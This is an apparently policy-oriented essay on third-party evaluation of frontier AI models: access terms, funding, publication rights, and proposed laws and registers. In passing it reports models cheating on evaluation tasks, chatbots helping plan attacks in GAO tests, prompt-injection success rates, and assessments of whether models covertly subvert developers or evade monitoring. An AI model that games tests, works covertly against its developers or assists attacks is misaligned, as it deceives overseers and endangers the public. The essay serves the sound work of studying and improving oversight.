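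Businesses choosing a product mostly see results from private evaluators, such as Vals AI's comparisons and Arena's ranking. CAISI has also published reports on DeepSeek and Kimi, but it offers nothing similar to buyers comparing American models. In December 2026, buyers could also read about Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public tests covering 17 indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its tasks 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time.

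A gap that large could matter to a company that plans to let an AI agent work unsupervised. To use the result, the company would need to know whether Gray Swan's 25 scenarios resemble its own work, but UA.News didn't describe them or say how many attempts each model made. The test must have involved repeated attempts or some kind of partial scoring to produce a rate of 0.8%, because one failure in 25 single attempts would be 4%.

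A buyer who read only about cheating might also misjudge security in general. In the tracker's tests of hidden malicious instructions, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding less than 3% of the time.

UA.News reported that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments and keeps editorial control, and that it had developed 12 other tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. It didn't mention that developers also use Gray Swan's work in their system cards. There are no known figures on how many buyers consult such trackers, or how many change their choice afterwards. Vals AI's growth suggests that some businesses value comparisons enough to pay for them, but we can learn little from it about those who only read the free rankings.

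### Legislators and government agencies

The results of the GAO's chatbot tests went directly to a legislator, Senator Hassan, who had requested the tests. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), she is to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She promised an early committee hearing on the dangers AI poses to domestic security and essential services, and called on Congress to pass legislation quickly.

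Hassan's statement that the threat was "no longer theoretical" was more definite than the GAO's findings, which left open how much the chatbots had helped and whether a real attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some of the chatbots' advice was wrong, including inaccurate maps and a suggested attack date that didn't match a scheduled event. As with METR's chart, the simple result spread more widely than the caveats.

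It's also hard to say how much difference the report made. Hassan was already concerned enough to request the investigation, so she might have held a hearing whatever it found. But the report gave her evidence from the government about four named products, which may help her persuade colleagues.

Private evaluators' findings often have to reach legislators through news stories and campaigners. Secure AI Now's newsletter used METR's *Frontier Risk Report* to argue for mandatory outside evaluation. Government test results can also reach Congress this way. CAISI's reports were one official source, and some members of Congress asked why they had stopped.

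Executive agencies are harder to study. The AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to equip governments with evidence about frontier AI, so British officials may learn much more from it than the public does. Private evaluators can also reach officials through partnerships, such as METR's with AISI and Scale AI's with CAISI. But outsiders can't see how often officials read either kind of result, and they can't see unpublished government results at all. If an agency changes its plans after a confidential briefing, the public may see the new policy without learning what prompted it.

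### Researchers and developers

Besides the headline figure, METR gives researchers its analysis code and much of the data behind the chart, so outsiders can recalculate its results, as ErnestScribbler did. But because METR hasn't released all of the data, ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the information.

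Developers often learn of a result before anyone else, and in more detail. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can also inform repeated rounds of testing and fixing before a company decides whether to release a model.

Public scores influence developers too. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other on METR's chart. So an evaluation meant to warn about AI's growing autonomy can also become a target for companies trying to increase that autonomy.

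### What followed 211 adverse findings

In the Belfer Center study of November 2026, Casper and his co-authors examined whether companies and policymakers act on the risks that outside evaluators find. They split the 449 reports they had collected into findings, about 2.5 per report, then applied a series of rules to decide which findings called for a response and which had received one.

| Group | What counted | Number |
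|---|---|---|
| All findings | Distinct findings about frontier models, from reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant-risk findings | Findings that met risk criteria set in advance | 179 |
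| No adequate public response | Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate mitigation that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed | 154 of 179 (86%) |
| Policy uptake | Adverse findings with a documented effect on policy | 40 of 211 (19%) |
| Binding action | Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

A mitigation can be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on who can use the model. A general statement that safety has improved doesn't count, and neither does a promise to publish more. After METR's November report, Anthropic announced that it would release its own analysis of its progress. This announcement might be very useful to readers, but it isn't a mitigation by this definition.

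The study leaves out many other uses of an evaluation. About four-fifths of the findings weren't in the adverse group. A company may reasonably respond to a reassuring result by releasing its model, and a business could use a neutral result to choose between products. The study also takes its definition of a hazard from the developers' own frameworks, so it gives little weight to subjects those frameworks tend to omit, such as bias. But companies would find it hard to dismiss a finding as irrelevant when it concerns a danger they have publicly promised to manage.

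The 19% for policy and the remaining 14% for companies are not directly comparable, because one is a share of 211 findings and the other of 179. The policy figure may also overstate how much governments do, since an official document can take up a finding without requiring anyone to change anything. Only one case of uptake involved binding action.

Companies may take a government's findings more seriously than a private evaluator's because a government can regulate them, but a private evaluator can embarrass them in public. The study's headline totals combine government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, so they can't show which group had more effect. Even separate totals could understate the effect of government institutes, which often test models before release, because a fault that the developer fixes at that stage may never appear in a public report.

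The main objection to the 86% figure is that companies may act on results without saying so. They may not want to admit a fault or reveal how a safeguard works. They may also see no reason to credit one evaluator for a new safeguard that had several causes. Brundage and colleagues do credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems that developers then fixed.

The size of this effect depends on how often companies announce what they do. Let r be the share of significant-risk findings that led to an adequate response, and d the share of those responses that the company publicly documented and attributed. Casper and his co-authors could count only the product of the two:

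r × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

If companies announce all their responses, they responded to 14% of the findings. If they announce half, they responded to 28%, and if they announce a quarter, they responded to 56%. They could even have responded to every finding and announced only 14% of their responses. The count does not show which of these is closest to the truth.

Timing could also lower the count. A finding from August 2026 had less than four months to produce a public response before the study appeared. Some of the 154 findings may have led to a response that Casper and his co-authors judged too vague or too small to count. The study therefore does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings.

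A company that credits an evaluator for one of the 25 documented responses might have made the same change anyway, perhaps because its own staff had found the fault. A response can also fail to work, and AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 had fixed the vulnerability AISI's experts found.

The objection is much weaker if the question is what the public can learn. An unannounced fix may make a product safer, but users can't tell that the danger is gone, and evaluators can't check the fix. Donors and legislators also lose evidence of which evaluations are worth funding. For 154 serious findings, readers know about a problem but have no specific, attributed account of the company's response.

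The companies' responses to the GAO show how hard it is to recognise when a company has acted on results without saying so. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported that the newer model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers, but nobody independently verified this. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the tests had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. The GAO's auditors couldn't determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

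## Which terms of access, payment and publication would inform the public?

Before an embedded assessment starts, the developer and the evaluator agree on who pays and on what the evaluator can see and publish. These terms largely determine what readers will learn, including whether they can tell that a company has removed something. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described the terms they had offered, and some evaluators also gave details.

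### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026 and excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears evaluators could leak architectural details because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share those details after an internal check if the stakes justify it.

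Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms give METR much more freedom than those for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's staff to approve the text.

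So far only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. According to CNA, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

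Accenture's AI business, Faculty, evaluates models, runs adversarial tests and checks whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for this work. It described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early, with more limited access and publication rights. Readers therefore need to know what access and publication rights an evaluator had before they interpret its report. For example, if SecureBio's review contains no serious criticism, SecureBio may have found nothing serious, or Anthropic may not have approved part of the text.

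Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Publicity may have strengthened METR's position, but the two sides may already have been close to agreement.

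### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It had supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but the new agreements also cover how it trains and monitors its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers among the resources OpenAI may provide, depending on the assessment.

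Apollo is to send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that it would be detectable in a model's reasoning.

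METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can question versions of the model saved at different stages. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

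| Evaluator and developer | Access | Payment | Publication | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk team's, with three exclusions | METR takes no fee | No approval needed, and METR can criticise redactions | Staff can share information as with a colleague |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Anthropic must approve | Not reported |
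| Accenture at Anthropic | Model and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | Not reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Not reported | Two reports, subject to redactions | Only staff OpenAI has authorised |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | Not reported | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not reported |
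| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | METR takes no fee | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests run after training | Not reported | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not reported |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The terms announced in November are narrower. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data merely for being unfavourable.

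If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

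OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

Those statements matter because Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a monitoring system missed a serious incident. Apollo could look for its own evidence only in the data OpenAI had agreed to provide. If OpenAI refused to confirm the incident, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

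The critics are right that this falls short of an employee's access, since an employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of evaluators, also thought the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on outside audits, without mentioning the September promise. Still, OpenAI calls this a first phase and has time to widen the access.

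The dispute is hard to separate from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but either way, employees who are considering contacting an assessor have reason to fear that misjudging the rules could get them fired.

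Evaluators need enough staff time to use the access they are given. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months, or six for each of its four claims. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a similar concern about Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about staffing is sound. An evaluator can partly address the problem by telling readers which questions it did not get to, as Apollo has promised to do.

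### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Staff of METR, SecureBio, Transluce and Vals AI also signed in a personal capacity. Such organisations could gain work from the arrangements the letter recommends, but its conditions are specific enough to compare with the agreements.

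The letter calls for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture's separate business promoting Anthropic's tools is hard to reconcile with this condition. Goodfire's case is less clear, because it reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence, but Mowshowitz thought its new role looked much like contract work.

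The signatories also want each company to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. Readers learn most about an evaluator's possible mistakes when another has examined the same evidence. Both developers have used more than one evaluator, but OpenAI's four have mostly separate tasks, so their reports may seldom address the same question.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the letter's standard, which is the access given to highly privileged employees doing comparable work, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data. Anthropic also excludes model architecture, which those exceptions don't cover. Its redaction rules are closer to what the signatories wanted, but the signatories also called for a time limit on the redaction process, which neither company's published terms appear to include. The published terms also don't mention direct communication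 with the company's board or funding that would continue after an unflattering report, both of which are in the letter.

A paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, calls for public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's plan for two reports from a four-month pilot would meet that pace, but only until the pilot ends. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. Anthropic's announced terms don't oblige METR to keep reporting at that rate, and a busy or short-staffed evaluator could let months pass between reports.

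Not everyone accepts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a longer standard that the letter cites as a model and that METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to adopt. It illustrates the standard's loopholes with an invented case in which a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father has been asked to invest in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

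According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the company they test owns them, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could publish its staff's recent employers and its donors' holdings, and bar staff from discussing jobs with a developer for a year after assessing it.

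Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. Disclosure does little to help, because everyone already knows that developers control access. His example is hypothetical, and METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that evaluators don't always give in to this pressure. But a better conflict-of-interest policy can't remove the pressure while the developer decides which evaluators get access again.

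### Laws and bills

A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers redactions, the selection of outside reviewers and what a review should contain. The first version took effect in September 2023, and by July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. A law would be harder for one company to change, but it would inform the public only if it required publication as well as testing.

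The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's SB 813 is similar. An early version from 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The private bodies would have reported combined results from their assessments to the legislature each year.

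A certificate would show the public that a model had met a standard, and combined results would show how models were doing overall, but neither would show how close a particular model had come to failing. The legal defence also gives developers a reason to want a pass, as drivers do with an emissions test, so an IVO could attract customers by being lenient. The licensing authority could reduce this risk by retesting a sample of models and withdrawing licences from IVOs that missed serious problems, but it would need its own expert testers.

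The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. The registry would help buyers and journalists check an auditor's background, but it wouldn't list the auditor's past audits or findings. A bad auditor could also present enrolment as official approval, unless the state made clear that it had not checked the auditor's competence.

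Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits. A fixed schedule prevents a developer from inviting auditors only when it expects good news, and readers could compare one year with the next if the findings were public. But AI changes a lot in a year. A person who looks up the latest report at a random time will find one that is six months old on average if reports are annual, or six weeks old if they are quarterly, plus the time the auditor took to write it. An annual audit is therefore better suited to a company's procedures, which change fairly slowly, than to the capabilities of its latest model.

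The European Union has been more specific about when an outsider must test a model. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The second draft already included external evaluation, as Measure 16. Under the final text of July 2025, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

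Most of the resulting information goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The definition of a "qualified" evaluator also matters, because the exception for a failed search could become important if few evaluators qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on this subject. Strict requirements would exclude incompetent evaluators, but could also let companies say more often that nobody suitable was available.

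| Measure | Main requirement | What the public could learn | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Government licenses IVOs | Which organisations the government trusts to check developers | Individual findings, unless the rules require their release |
| SB 813, 2025 version | State designates private certifiers | Which models have a certificate, and combined results | How narrowly a model passed |
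| AB 1405, 2025 version | Auditors enrol with the state | Who the auditors are | What they found |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Changes from year to year, if findings are public | Problems that arise and disappear between audits |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluation of models with systemic risk | Summaries, where necessary | The full report sent to the AI Office |

To give the public more information, a legislature could combine parts of these measures, such as the external evaluation in the EU's Code and a duty to publish each evaluator's main conclusion. Most of the burden would fall on developers, which would have to prepare more evidence for outsiders and might delay releases. Applying the rule only to frontier models could limit this burden.

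### Who pays, and who chooses

Pooled funding would address an evaluator's fear of losing a client. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would pay the evaluators. If four developers each paid an evaluator a quarter of its income directly, a harsh report about one would put that quarter at risk. With a pool, that developer couldn't cut the evaluator's fee by itself.

A voluntary pool can also fail if one company provides half of the money and threatens to leave, because this puts pressure on every evaluator, including those that have never criticised that company. Compulsory contributions, perhaps based on spending on computing, would prevent this. The main objection is that large contributors could still try to influence the people who run the fund. Those people should not work for the contributors, and the fund could publish every grant so that outsiders could check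 whether critical evaluators stopped receiving money.

Pooling also costs more than direct payment, since somebody has to collect the contributions, judge proposals and check the work. It would change little for METR, which already refuses fees and still needs developers' permission to see their unreleased models.

A neutral body could deal with that problem by choosing the evaluators too. CNA notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. If a neutral body assigned the work, pleasing the developer would not affect an evaluator's chance of future assignments. The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence for this approach outside AI, since it combined assignment with new payment rules and made pollution auditors more truthful.

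But the AI field is much smaller than the market for pollution audits. If only three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons and there is one assignment a year, each will get one every three years on average and would struggle to keep expert staff in between. The body assigning evaluators would also need enough technical knowledge to match them with questions. Otherwise, it might send a coding specialist to assess a biology test.

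Developers will object that they can't choose whom to trust with their secrets. The body that assigns evaluators could let them reject one evaluator, or any evaluator for a stated security reason, and publish how often each company did so. If a government ran the body, officials could favour evaluators that suited their policy, so evaluators would face less commercial pressure but more political pressure. An independent board with fixed terms would reduce both, though politicians would still have to appoint it.

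### A register of commissioned evaluations

Even with pooled funding or neutral assignment, a developer could commission five evaluations elsewhere and publish only the best. A public register would prevent this by requiring the developer to enter the evaluator's name, the subject and the model version before the work began, and later to add the result or the reason for withholding it. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same purpose.

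The register would be useful even if many results stayed confidential. Suppose it lists 10 evaluations of a model's hacking ability, and the developer has published six, all reassuring. Without the register, readers would see only those six results. From the register, they would learn that four more evaluations existed and that the number of reassuring results could be anywhere from six to 10, and they could ask about the missing four.

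Running a register would be fairly cheap, but people would have to agree on what counts as an evaluation. Developers would spend time recording trivial tests if every informal one counted, but they could avoid the register by asking for "advice" if only formal contracts did. They could also avoid it by doing more testing in-house, where they already run most of the evaluations they cite, so a good register would have to include major internal tests.

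An early entry could reveal that a company had an unreleased model or was worried about a particular danger. Such entries could stay sealed until the model's release or for a fixed period. A more serious objection is that developers may avoid looking for problems if they know outsiders will hear about the search. METR acknowledged a similar drawback of disclosure in a preliminary June 2025 paper, according to a summary by PulseAugur. A register works best alongside a duty to test, because then a developer can't avoid unfavorable entries by commissioning no evaluations.

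### Protecting people who test without permission

Outsiders can test a commercially available model without an agreement with its developer, but the developer can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from both. It would matter most to academics and small organisations, who can't easily afford a lawsuit, and would add evaluators that developers hadn't chosen.

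Signatories to the EU's Code agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing and publishing, as long as the evaluators avoid certain harms, such as deliberately misusing private user data, and follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits to apply inside companies too.

The main objection to this protection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Registration in advance would make that harder, but it would also warn the company that a test was coming. The GAO avoided giving such a warning in its study of chatbots. Developers might also have to pay staff to distinguish tests from attacks. The protection wouldn't reveal much about unreleased models, because a promise not to sue researchers doesn't give them access to those models.

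If an assessor may interview only employees on an approved list, the list may omit someone with an important concern. A company could instead let any employee speak privately to the assessor about safety, and keep customer data and trade secrets out of the published report. Some employees might reveal secrets the assessor didn't need to know, but the assessor would already be bound to keep them confidential.

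### Three tiers of readers

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes three tiers of reporting. Only the company and the body overseeing the verification organization would receive the full findings. The tiers offer an alternative to a developer either publishing everything or keeping everything to itself.

In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind a central estimate. If an overseeing body had received the full version, its experts could have checked the calculation and published an opinion on it. Readers would still have had to trust somebody, but they would have had a second judgement from people who had seen the evidence.

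Tiers also make it easier to withhold information from the public. A company that would be embarrassed to suppress a whole report may willingly give it to the overseeing body and ask for a short, vague public summary. The rules should therefore set a minimum for the public version, such as the main conclusion, the version tested, the limits on access and the number of redactions. The overseer could also become too close to the industry. Publishing its reviewers' names and financial interests would help, but the reviewers would probably come from the same small group of experts as the evaluators.

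Redaction rules may not cover information that was never in the text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February report, METR said that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A rule that lets evaluators challenge redactions should also let them challenge omissions.

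### What happens if secrets leak

Giving an evaluator more access increases what it could leak. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. The incidents are still a reason to take developers' fears of leaks seriously, since an evaluator that works inside several companies could become an attractive target.

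Evaluators can reduce the danger with internal controls. METR (2026) allows only approved software on its computers and prevents researchers from reading transcripts of models they aren't authorised to see. It also separates its team inside Anthropic from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. That separation protects secrets but keeps useful knowledge from spreading within METR. A small evaluator may not have the money or staff for similar controls.

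Developers can also learn evaluators' secrets if they see the test questions their models are answering. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have neglected this risk and examines remedies based on cryptography and special hardware. In principle, these would let an evaluator run a hidden test on a hidden model, with each side seeing only the score.

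Technical protection of a company's secrets would suit a fixed set of questions better than an embedded assessment. An assessor who wants to know why a monitoring system failed has to read documents, follow unexpected leads and talk to people. Technical protection can't easily separate relevant information from secrets, because the same information is often both. Details of a model's training, for example, may be commercially valuable and also explain why it misbehaves. A neutral reviewer could settle disputes over disclosing such details case by case, though this would delay publication.

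### Public, private or both?

Relying only on government institutes would solve part of the access problem, because a legislature can authorise them to inspect models without the developer's consent. Anthropic also says CAISI and AISI have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. But the public would see the findings only if officials were willing to publish them, and CAISI's officials no longer are.

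Relying only on private evaluators avoids that dependence on officials, but it gives donors and customers more say over what is studied and developers more say over access. The evaluators can also have staff and funders in common with the industry. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some METR staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Such connections give sceptical readers a reason to want a second source, though they don't show that a finding is wrong, and former employees often know where to look.

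A simple calculation shows why having both isn't sufficient by itself. Let c be the chance that outsiders get access to an unreleased model, g the chance that a government institute with access publishes a result, and p the same chance for a private evaluator. If the two decide independently whether to publish, the chance that the public sees at least one result is

c × [1 − (1 − g)(1 − p)]

Suppose the developer grants access with probability c = 0.6. Given access, a private evaluator publishes with probability p = 0.5 and a government institute independently publishes with probability g = 0.2. With these invented values, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the private evaluator alone and 0.12 for the government institute alone. If private evaluators always published, the chance would rise only to 0.60, because the developer would still refuse access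 in 40% of cases. Guaranteed access alone would also raise it to 0.60, and it would reach 1 only if access were guaranteed and private evaluators always published.

This suggests that governments and private evaluators should divide the work according to what each can do. A government could require developers to grant access, set security rules and test for threats that take classified knowledge to assess. Private evaluators could test everything else and publish their results without permission from the developer or the government. Both should investigate some of the same questions about the most serious dangers, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

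If the work were divided, developers would have to support more than one set of testers, and some would complain, with reason, about answering the same questions twice. A subject might also go untested because each side assumed the other was covering it. A published list of who was testing what would prevent such gaps, and it could be kept in the same register as the commissioned evaluations. Classified subjects would need only a general entry, such as "biological weapons, government test completed", with no score or method.
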